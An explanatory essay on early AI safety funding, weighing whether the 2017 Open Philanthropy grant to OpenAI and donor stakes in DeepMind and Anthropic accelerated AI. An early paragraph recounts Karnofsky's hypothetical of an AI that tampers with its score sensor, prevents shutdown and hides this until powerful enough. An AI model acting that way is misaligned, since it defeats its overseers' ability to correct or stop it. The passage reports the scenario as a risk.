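# Did Early AI Safety Funding Speed Up AI, and Did That Risk Justify Spending Slowly?

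## Early AI safety funding and the argument for holding it back

AI safety funding is the money donors give to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Until about 2015 there was very little of it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Then a few very rich donors began contributing, and by 2025 yearly funding had reached several hundred million dollars.

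Some early AI safety funding went to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of it trained people who later worked there. Critics conclude that the donors helped bring the danger closer. Others share that worry but think it made sense for donors to give little, and late, if a well-meant grant could so easily do harm.

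### The donors and what they feared

Elon Musk made the first large gift in January 2015, when he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). By July the institute had picked 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that.

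Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how a donation or a career can do the most good. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, count $330 million in AI risk grants from Open Philanthropy by 2023.

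Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the other steady source of funding. By his own account, his grants across all causes totaled $22 million in 2021 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*) and $51 million in 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019. AI projects received 86% of the roughly $34 million in its 2025 round, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

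The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, pools donations and mostly backs individuals and small projects. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey with data up to 2024, puts the fund's median AI safety grant at $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund was large but short-lived. It opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects by August, and closed in November when the exchange went bankrupt.

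Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote the fullest early statement of the donors' worries in his 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought catastrophe could come from misuse, for instance by terrorists or an authoritarian government, or from an accident in which a capable system pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

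His example of an accident starts from a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable program of the same type, given access to the real world, may tamper with the sensor that reports its score and then prevent anyone from switching the program off. It might do this only once it was powerful enough to succeed, so earlier tests could miss the problem. Karnofsky added that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might skimp on precautions.

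He also thought it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field. He had in mind alarmist press coverage, premature regulation, and AI researchers turning hostile to the whole subject. He did not list faster AI among these harms, and even counted slower AI development among the costs of bad regulation.

### How much they spent

Nobody has kept a single set of accounts for the field, so the yearly totals come from several people who counted different things.

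| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Whole field (AI Impacts) |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, but a forecast |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*) |
| 2024 | $111 million, probably well over $200 million | Main funders; the text below explains the gap |
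| 2025 | About $540 million | Main funders, with some double counting |

The largest funder's record is the best guide to funding from 2018 to 2022. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to that funder's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found a rise of about $9 million a year, though the line accounts for only about 40% of the variation.

The 2024 figure needs the most care. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up to $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but it relies on public grant databases, which leave a lot out. A commenter under *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warned that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it spent $168 million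 on technical safety, security and field-building in 2024. Replacing the $63.6 million with that number raises the field's total to about $216 million. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a still higher total of $450–750 million, since it puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion and at roughly 20 times AI safety philanthropy. The $111.2 million total is almost certainly too low, and it is hard to know how much the $450–750 million estimate depends on a broader definition of AI safety.

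*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at about $400 million and that of the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

None of these later totals includes what the labs spend on their own safety teams, for which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a rough guess of $32 million a year across four companies. The early totals do include industry, which makes them slightly misleading. As AI Impacts pointed out, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit post for a job at OpenAI would count for roughly ten times as much money in its estimates, though their work might not be ten times as valuable.

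### Why one grant can serve both safety and capabilities

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work is research or engineering that makes those systems more powerful, such as halving the cost of training a model. AI safety work is research, policy and training meant to reduce catastrophic risks, such as drafting a rule on reporting AI accidents. Plenty of work falls between the two.

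Stopping a program from tampering with its own score removes a danger, but it also makes the program worth more, since nobody wants to buy a system that fakes its results. Karnofsky's 2016 list of promising safety problems included the "reliability and usability" of machine learning, and any company selling machine learning products would want progress on both.

Tests of AI models can also serve both safety and capabilities work. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. Governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of them to check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a pandemic. But a developer can also use a hard test as a training target. Open Philanthropy also funded ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a programme that trains newcomers in safety research,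 and its alumni now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The programme reports that about 80% of alumni work in safety and security, but skill in machine learning is also useful to teams that make models more capable.

Spillover occurs when people or findings that donors paid for as safety work end up in capabilities work. Campos and Schiff note that people in the field often speak of "capabilities externalities" when a project adds to AI progress, and so to the risk, as a side effect. At least one organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, has acted on this worry. It runs shared facilities for the AI safety community, and it closed one of its main programmes because its leaders could not tell whether the programme had done more good or harm.

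### The argument for restraint

A grant backfires when it makes the outcome it was meant to prevent more likely. The argument for having spent slowly rests on the risk that grants would backfire, and has five premises.

1. Some safety-motivated money, people or research sped up AI.
2. The speed-up did enough harm to rival the good done.
3. Funders could not reliably tell in advance which grants would backfire.
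4. Waiting would have taught funders more than it cost.
5. This worry, and not something else, is what held the money back.

Therefore, slow spending was defensible.

The first premise is causal. Speeding up AI, or accelerating it, means making a given level of capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. To show that a grant did this, one has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. It isn't enough to show that a lab took a donor's money and later built something powerful. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher who wins a grant for a line of work that ten other teams are also pursuing. If those teams would have found her results anyway, her grant changed very little. Likewise, if a second investor was ready to fund a lab, the donor's money only replaced the investor's, which is called displacement.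 Defenders of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI have made this argument.

Premise 2 is about the size of the harm. Suppose safety funding brought some dangerous system forward by a month. How much harm that did depends on whether people would have used the extra month, for example to finish a safety technique or pass a law. The harm must then be weighed against what the same funding achieved, such as the research it paid for and the people it brought into the field. To "rival" these benefits, the harm need not exceed them, but it must be large enough to put the overall verdict in doubt.

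The third premise concerns what donors could foresee at the time. In 2016 a donor could not know which company would matter ten years later. Campos and Schiff list some of what a donor would need to know to judge a lab: the technical path AI will take, the company's culture, and its leaders' true intentions. Much of this is hidden or still in the future. A funder who doesn't know whether an action's total effect is good or bad faces sign uncertainty, which is worse than ordinary doubt about how much good a grant will do. In an exchange under his 2021 overview, Tallinn called the question of negative side effects a "potential expected value spoiler" for nearly all work aimed at the long-term future, because the intended benefits lie several causal steps away.

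The fourth premise concerns timing. A foundation that keeps its money this year can spend it next year, when it may know more about whether spending it helps or harms. This benefit is called the option value of waiting. But waiting also delays everything the money would have started in the meantime. A field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use well with its current people and organisations, is limited and grows slowly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to what became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, giving $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now have around 100, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A funder who waited until 2025 could not have bought those six years of growth, however much it spent.

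Premise 5, unlike the others, concerns motive. The first four, if true, would show that spending slowly was a good policy, but not that anyone chose it for that reason. A foundation might have spent slowly because it couldn't hire staff, or because nobody got round to the decision. Any good result would then have been luck, and the argument couldn't be used to credit the funders with good judgement.

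### A bad grant and too much spending

The claim that a particular grant was a mistake doesn't imply that total spending should have been lower, or vice versa, though people often conflate the two complaints.

Suppose a foundation gives away $100 million over five years, $30 million to an AI company and $70 million to university groups. The company uses its share to build stronger systems sooner, and the net effect is bad. The $30 million grant was a mistake, but perhaps the foundation should have given that money to more university groups, in which case the right total is still $100 million. To conclude that the foundation should have given only $70 million, a critic must also claim that it had no other use for the $30 million that was better than keeping it.

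Total funding can also be too high without any single grant looking like a mistake. Ten training programmes might each look worthwhile but together produce more graduates than safety organisations can hire, so the surplus goes to capabilities teams.

A person can also regret one grant and want more spending overall. Someone could think that Open Philanthropy should never have funded OpenAI and still agree with Berger, who wrote in 2025 that the funder's spending on technical safety in 2024 had been "too slow".

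Premise 3 connects the two complaints in the argument for restraint. A funder who can identify the bad grants in advance can drop them and keep the rest, so only a funder who can't do this has to cut good grants along with bad ones. That funder must also be unable to tell which kinds of grant are riskier. If funders could have foreseen in 2016 that money for frontier labs was riskier than money for, say, policy research, a simple rule against funding labs would have avoided much of the danger, and total spending could have stayed the same or risen.

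## What the 2017 grant to OpenAI changed

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a San Francisco nonprofit about 15 months old. The grant is better documented than any other AI safety donation to a frontier lab. Open Philanthropy published its reasons, OpenAI had to file yearly tax returns, and several of the people involved testified under oath in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

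Critics fear that the grant accelerated AI. If an AI system first passes some difficult exam in May, and without the grant none would have passed until June, the counterfactual acceleration is one month. This is measured by the first system from any lab, so a grant can speed up the lab that receives it but barely change the field's pace if a rival was about to pass the exam anyway.

### The terms and the reasoning

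Open Philanthropy (2017) committed $10 million a year for three years in general support to OpenAI. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit the office about once a week. He also planned to argue for high-quality basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

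Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It expected that a close relationship with such a company from early on would leave it better placed to respond to events, help safety researchers do good work inside the company, and make safety research more respectable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy looked for companies that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best.

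The idea of a partnership seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, which proposed this grant after OpenAI asked about money for safety research. Without the partnership, Open Philanthropy might still have made a grant for safety research alone, with no board seat.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which wrote in the same announcement that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind rested in large part on its technical advisers' views.

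The announcement does not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art and counted this as a reason for the partnership. It expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", so it evidently thought the money would do more good than harm even without the board seat.

OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy did warn that labs might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. Its private reasoning may have gone further, since it told readers that it couldn't convey its full thinking on the size of the grant. But its plans for reviewing the grant didn't mention the pace of AI progress either. It planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI's leaders still shared its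 views, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups. Faster progress at OpenAI would have counted in the grant's favour on that last question.

### An objection from April 2017

Within weeks of the announcement, Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that a second leading lab would push the first into a race. DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else, he wrote, and a lab with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work when a system starts to look dangerous. Two close rivals would each have a reason to skip precautions, because each would trust itself more than the other and fear that the other would finish first. He thought OpenAI's policy of publishing its results made matters worse because it would help other groups catch up, including some that might care less about safety.

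Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do a different kind of harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from people working on how to control such systems.

Hoffman objected to OpenAI's existence more than to the grant. He observed that Open Philanthropy didn't regard OpenAI as short of money and that the grant was really paying for Karnofsky to have influence there, which would also take up a good deal of Karnofsky's time. But even if OpenAI was dangerous, $30 million may not have made it much more dangerous, and Hoffman didn't try to estimate the difference.

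Readers who replied to him mostly disputed the idea of a two-lab race. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups older than OpenAI. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was coming but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has deep roots in Korea, Japan and China, and Schreiber expected those countries to respond with much larger investments. A third reader thought people would take safety more seriously from an organisation that also did excellent capabilities research, which was close to Open Philanthropy's view.

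The exchange bears on what donors could foresee. Hoffman reported that he had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI risk community and found nobody willing to personally defend its founders' original conception of it. If that is accurate, the worry was common before he published, and Open Philanthropy could have heard it by asking around. But the replies to Hoffman were reasonable too, and a donor who read the whole discussion in April 2017 might still have been unsure whether OpenAI would make AI arrive sooner.

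### Whether OpenAI needed the money

Years later, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its board seat. Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for the grant, replied after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant at effectively 0%. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next funding round earlier than it did, in 2019. He also thought its original backers might have given more instead. He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had added to the acceleration of AI, and hoped it had slowed things down.

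A critic replied that few people feared a world without OpenAI. The critic thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from another funder, and so would have moved more slowly. A board seat seemed a lot to give in return if OpenAI had easier ways to raise the money.

Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give board seats to their largest backers. He remembered Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and making clear that it was free to refuse. An email from the trial is consistent with his account. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman sent Musk a plan for an AI lab and suggested Moskovitz as one of five people to govern it, according to The Verge (2026). Altman had wanted Moskovitz involved from early on, so the offer of a seat in 2017 needn't have been a sign of desperation. The email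 also shows that Moskovitz had a long connection with the people whose need for money he was judging.

Another critic in the discussion argued that the money might have mattered anyway, comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winner, meaning a model impressive enough to attract far more money. The chance of at least one winner in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A lab with no other funds could buy 30 draws with $30 million, giving it a 26% chance of a winner. But the gain shrinks as the lab's other funds grow, because a rich lab will probably find a winner without the extra draws. For a lab that already has $970 million, another $30 million raises the chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

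A defender of the grant argued that OpenAI could have drawn on the $1 billion in commitments that its founders announced in 2015, but most of that money never arrived. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show only $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2021. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk gave roughly $38 million of the $1 billion he had initially pledged. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore more than a fifth of all donations in those years, so the critic was right that the grant was large beside OpenAI's other donations. In the urn model, the grant raises the chance of a winner from about 64% to 74%, but the price and odds of each draw are invented, so the ten-point gain isn't an estimate of the grant's real effect.

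The weaker part of the model is the assumption that a lab needs a winning ball to raise more money. One participant in the discussion had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had watched it raise many rounds of funding without one. Vicarious only needed an investor who liked the story and saw smaller results along the way. If OpenAI could have done the same, it would have responded to a run of unlucky draws by selling shares at a lower price and continuing its research.

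### How much time the grant bought

A rough estimate of the counterfactual acceleration multiplies three quantities:

acceleration = (grant ÷ OpenAI's yearly spending) × (chance that nobody else supplies the money) × (share of OpenAI's delay that slows the whole field)

One forum post about the grant took its numbers from Wikipedia, which put OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2017 at $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses. That implies spending of about $32 million a year, so $30 million would have kept OpenAI running for roughly eleven months. If there was a 5% chance that nobody else would have filled the gap, the expected delay to OpenAI from losing the grant is 5% of eleven months, or about 17 days. If a fifth of that delay would have carried over to the whole field, the grant brought AI forward by a little over three days.

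Eleven months is the longest possible delay only if OpenAI would have survived the shortage. A lab that can't pay its researchers may lose them and never recover. Even then, many of OpenAI's researchers would have done similar work at Google or Facebook, so the field would have lost much less time than OpenAI did.

The tax returns make it possible to check these inputs.

| Year | Donations received | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
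|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |

OpenAI spent a little less in 2017 than the Wikipedia figure implies, but its costs then rose by 80% in a year. The grant came in yearly instalments of $10 million, each of which covered about 4.2 months at the 2017 rate of spending but 2.3 months at the 2018 rate. The nonprofit's expenses fell sharply in 2019 because OpenAI had moved its main work into the new for-profit company, which could raise money from investors, so the last instalment probably made little difference. Without that instalment, the grant covered about six and a half months of spending (198 days) instead of eleven months.

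The 5% is harder to defend. OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million, enough for about three months of spending at that year's rate. If it had spent just as much without the first $10 million, and nobody had made up the difference, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets by $2.9 million at the end of the year. Without the second $10 million, that gap would have grown to $17.8 million by the end of 2018. In practice, OpenAI would have had to cut its spending or find other money.

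Other money was not easy to find. In autumn 2017 OpenAI's founders failed to agree on a for-profit company because Musk wanted majority ownership and control. Altman testified that Musk then stopped giving $5 million a quarter, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. That was $20 million a year, twice what Open Philanthropy was giving. Altman recalled running OpenAI "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half. The major donors included Good Ventures, games executive Gabe Newell, Amazon Web Services and a foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

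Altman had a reason to emphasize the shortage, because he was defending the decision to create a for-profit company and argued that donors could never have paid for the computing power OpenAI needed. The court didn't settle whether he was right. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. But Altman's figure for 2018 matches the $49.9 million in the tax return. A lab that seeks $100 million and gets $50 million has probably already asked most of the donors it can think of, so OpenAI wouldn't have found another $10 million elsewhere if Good Ventures hadn't given.

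Investors might have replaced the grant, though. OpenAI's leaders had been discussing a for-profit company since August 2017. Altman testified that a victory over top human players in the video game Dota 2 that year had convinced them they needed far more computing power, and far more money to buy it. A shortage of money could have pushed them to sell shares earlier, as Moskovitz supposed. Since few untapped donors remained but investors were a real possibility, the chance that nobody would have replaced the grant could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

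The share of a delay at OpenAI that would have carried over to the whole field is the hardest input to check. In 2017 OpenAI was one of at least six strong industrial research groups, and the others would have kept making progress without it, so a tenth is plausible. But OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and its success helped draw rivals and investors into a race to build larger models. If a delay at OpenAI in 2018 would also have delayed ChatGPT, the share could be closer to half. Open Philanthropy's own case for the grant also suggests a higher share. It was paying for a board seat at OpenAI because it expected the company to have an extraordinary influence on how AI developed, including its pace.

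| Chance that nobody replaces the money | Expected delay at OpenAI | Delay to the field if a tenth carries over | Delay to the field if half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| 25% | 50 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| 50% | 99 days | 10 days | 50 days |

The most plausible range is a few days to a few weeks. Getting to fifty days requires making the most damaging assumption in both places.

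The grant's true effect might be negative, although the formula can't give a negative answer. If a shortage of money would have led OpenAI to sell shares in 2018, the grant delayed the arrival of investors' money. Microsoft alone eventually put in $13 billion, and getting sums on that scale even a month earlier could have sped up OpenAI more than the $30 million grant did. A poorer OpenAI might also have given in to Musk's demand for control in 2017, and nobody can say how fast it would have gone under him. The estimate covers only the cash, but Open Philanthropy's approval may also have encouraged people who worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, and their work could have mattered more than the money.

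Donors could not have done this calculation in 2017 with the same information. Musk was still OpenAI's biggest backer when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, so the grant looked like a modest addition to a well-funded lab's budget. A year later Musk had left, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million was a fifth of that year's donations to OpenAI.

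### What the board seat achieved

Many defenders of the grant would accept a few days' acceleration in exchange for even a small, lasting increase in the attention OpenAI paid to safety. Whether the grant produced that increase depends on what Karnofsky did with his board seat, about which there is little public evidence.

The tax returns collected by ProPublica list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky kept room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that he wasn't sure what he could legally share, and that any one director's effect is hard to establish. Another forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. That may be true, but the account is second-hand and outsiders can't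 check it.

The best-documented decision of those years was to create the for-profit company. Altman testified that the board approved it after Musk resigned in February 2018, while Karnofsky was a director. The nonprofit's board kept formal control, which a safety-minded director could count as a success. But the change also let OpenAI raise billions of dollars for larger models and gave investors a strong interest in turning them into products quickly, a tradeoff Karnofsky either accepted or couldn't prevent.

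In January 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast about grants that might have done harm, and gave OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky didn't agree that it was net negative, though he added "but I don't know". He accepted that, all else being equal, faster AI leaves less time to prepare and "is a bad thing", a consideration missing from the 2017 announcement. But he thought OpenAI had set good precedents, and guessed that without it a similar company would exist that cared less about the risks. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he compares the grant with Open Philanthropy's others, so it isn't clear whether he thought it better or worse than most.

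Karnofsky was judging his own work, and he spoke ten months before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as CEO. He had left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic, a rival lab. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. Some observers guess that Karnofsky recommended her, but the grant announced in 2017 gave a board seat only to him, so it is uncertain how much of what Toner did can be attributed to the grant.

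In November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. He testified in 2026 that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me". The tax return for 2024 lists Altman as a director again, along with D'Angelo but none of the other three who dismissed him.

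Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses at the trial (Fortune, 2026). According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer told Altman in court that both women, Sutskever and the former technology chief Mira Murati had all testified that Altman had lied to them or misled them. Altman disagreed and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. If the four witnesses are right, the board did its job as an overseer by noticing a serious problem and acting on it.

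The board still failed to keep Altman out. Some defenders of the grant point out that for a few days it seemed quite possible he would be gone for good, and that if he had stayed away, people would now call the seat a bargain. They are right that luck played a part, but the board was in a much weaker position than in 2017. OpenAI then depended on donations, and a donor who gave $10 million a year could expect its leaders to listen. By 2023 it depended on Microsoft's billions and on employees who could quit together. The directors still had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors. Open Philanthropy had expected its influence to be worth most once OpenAI became extraordinarily important, but by then its side had far less bargaining power.

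The grant's influence, like its money, should be compared with what would have happened without it. OpenAI might have appointed directors who worried about AI risk even if no one had paid for a seat. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since given a board seat to Paul Christiano, the former housemate named in the 2017 disclosures. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. OpenAI appointed him years after it received the last of Open Philanthropy's money.

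## Safety-minded investment in DeepMind and Anthropic

Some donors who worried about AI also bought shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were early investors in DeepMind. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied much of Anthropic's early funding. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, listed these stakes alongside the OpenAI grant and asked what would have happened if nobody had offered the money.

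Defenders of such investments usually argue that they do no harm and may do some good, because they displace other investors. If an investor worried about safety buys shares that an indifferent one would have bought, the company ends up with the same amount of money, but one of its owners now cares about safety.

### When a worried investor does no harm

The defence of these investments holds only if the round would have filled anyway, at about the same time and on similar terms. The investor must also gain some influence over the company, since otherwise the purchase does no good, and the investor's presence must not attract further money.

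A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Let x be the size of the investment, d the share of it that other investors would have supplied, and m the further money that each dollar attracts. Compared with the counterfactual, the company gains

x(1 − d + m)

which is zero only if every dollar the company gains is a dollar it would have had anyway. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million, others would have supplied $9 million of it, and the investor's good name brings in another $5 million. The company is then $6 million richer than it would have been.

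Full displacement might not keep money out of AI either, because the displaced investor still has the cash and may invest it in a rival lab. If half of the displaced $9 million goes to rivals, the field gains $10.5 million, slightly more than the worried investor spent.

It is also hard for a safety-minded investor to both displace other investors and gain influence. A company with many willing investors can turn away anyone who asks for awkward conditions, while a company with no other offers will accept the conditions, but then the safety-minded investor isn't displacing anybody. The defence works best in the special case where the founders could get money from ordinary investors but would rather have it from people who share their concerns.

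### DeepMind and the meeting with Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Few investors took that goal seriously at the time. The organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran a yearly conference on the future of AI called the Singularity Summit. According to Remmelt, the summit gave Hassabis and Legg a chance to pitch to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who became their biggest investor.

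The introduction cannot be defended on the grounds that it displaced another investor, because the institute put up no money of its own. Whatever Thiel invested because of the meeting was new money for DeepMind. How much the introduction mattered depends on whether Hassabis would soon have found Thiel, or someone like him, another way. He probably would have found someone eventually. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also bought shares before Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, and investors became much more interested in AI after 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests by wide margins.

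The introduction may therefore have brought DeepMind's start forward by some months, or at most a year or two. That is a guess, but even the low end probably exceeds the OpenAI grant's effect on OpenAI. An inexpensive conference can matter more than a large grant if it brings the right people together when money is scarce. The field as a whole may have sped up by less, because Google had started its own deep learning group in 2011 and would have hired many of the same researchers.

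The displacement defence is more plausible for Tallinn and Musk. They weren't the main source of DeepMind's early money, and a new company with one famous backer can usually find others. The claim that they had influence is harder to defend. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. He learned a good deal, but when Google set out to buy DeepMind, he tried and failed to arrange a rival purchase. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the sale, but it never published the members' names. After the sale, the early investors no longer held shares or had a formal say in the company.

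Musk's investment in DeepMind may even have made the race worse by giving him an inside view of the company's progress. He came to fear that Google would control the most powerful AI, which was one of his main reasons for helping to found OpenAI in 2015. Without a stake in DeepMind, he might have worried less and not helped found OpenAI. But he also followed AI closely in other ways, and would probably have heard about DeepMind's progress anyway.

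Remmelt also lists the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference, which Musk attended in the year he co-founded OpenAI. The link between the conference and OpenAI is weak, because Musk was already alarmed enough to make his large gift to the institute that month, and Sam Altman didn't send him the plan for a lab until June. Nobody has shown that the conference changed what either man did.

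### Whether others would have funded Anthropic

Dario Amodei began looking for investors in early 2021, soon after he and several colleagues left OpenAI. He approached Tallinn, among others, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026).

| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
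| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn (who led the round), Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt |
| April 2022 | $580 million | FTX, with about $500 million |
| By February 2023 | About $300 million | Google |
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | Amazon |

Other investors would probably have readily replaced the safety-minded ones in the first round. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-3, the language model that had impressed the industry in 2020, and venture capital was plentiful in 2021. Schmidt's investment suggests that the company also appealed to people outside the AI safety community. If others would have supplied 90% of the $124 million, safety-minded investors added about $12 million to Anthropic's funding, even counting the whole round as safety-minded.

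FTX's $500 million is much harder to dismiss. In the spring of 2022, technology shares were falling, Anthropic had no product on sale, and ChatGPT hadn't yet shown investors how popular a language model could be. Some investors hesitated even after ChatGPT's success. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, passed on Anthropic in 2023 and now calls that a mistake (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns*). Bessemer Venture Partners did invest, but warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of the money (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). If experienced investors had such doubts in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic would have struggled to raise $500 million from them in 2022.

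Even if others would have supplied as much as 90% of FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, the remaining $50 million is more than the whole OpenAI grant. If others would have supplied half, Anthropic gained $250 million it would not otherwise have had.

FTX was a business buying shares, but it arguably belongs in this story because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, and its charitable arm was funding AI safety projects in the same months. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's support had also marked Anthropic as the lab for people who worried about AI. If their approval helped bring in FTX, each dollar of the first round attracted about four more in the second, and the first round looks much less harmless. However, Bankman-Fried might well have invested without their approval, because he belonged to the same social circles as Anthropic's founders.

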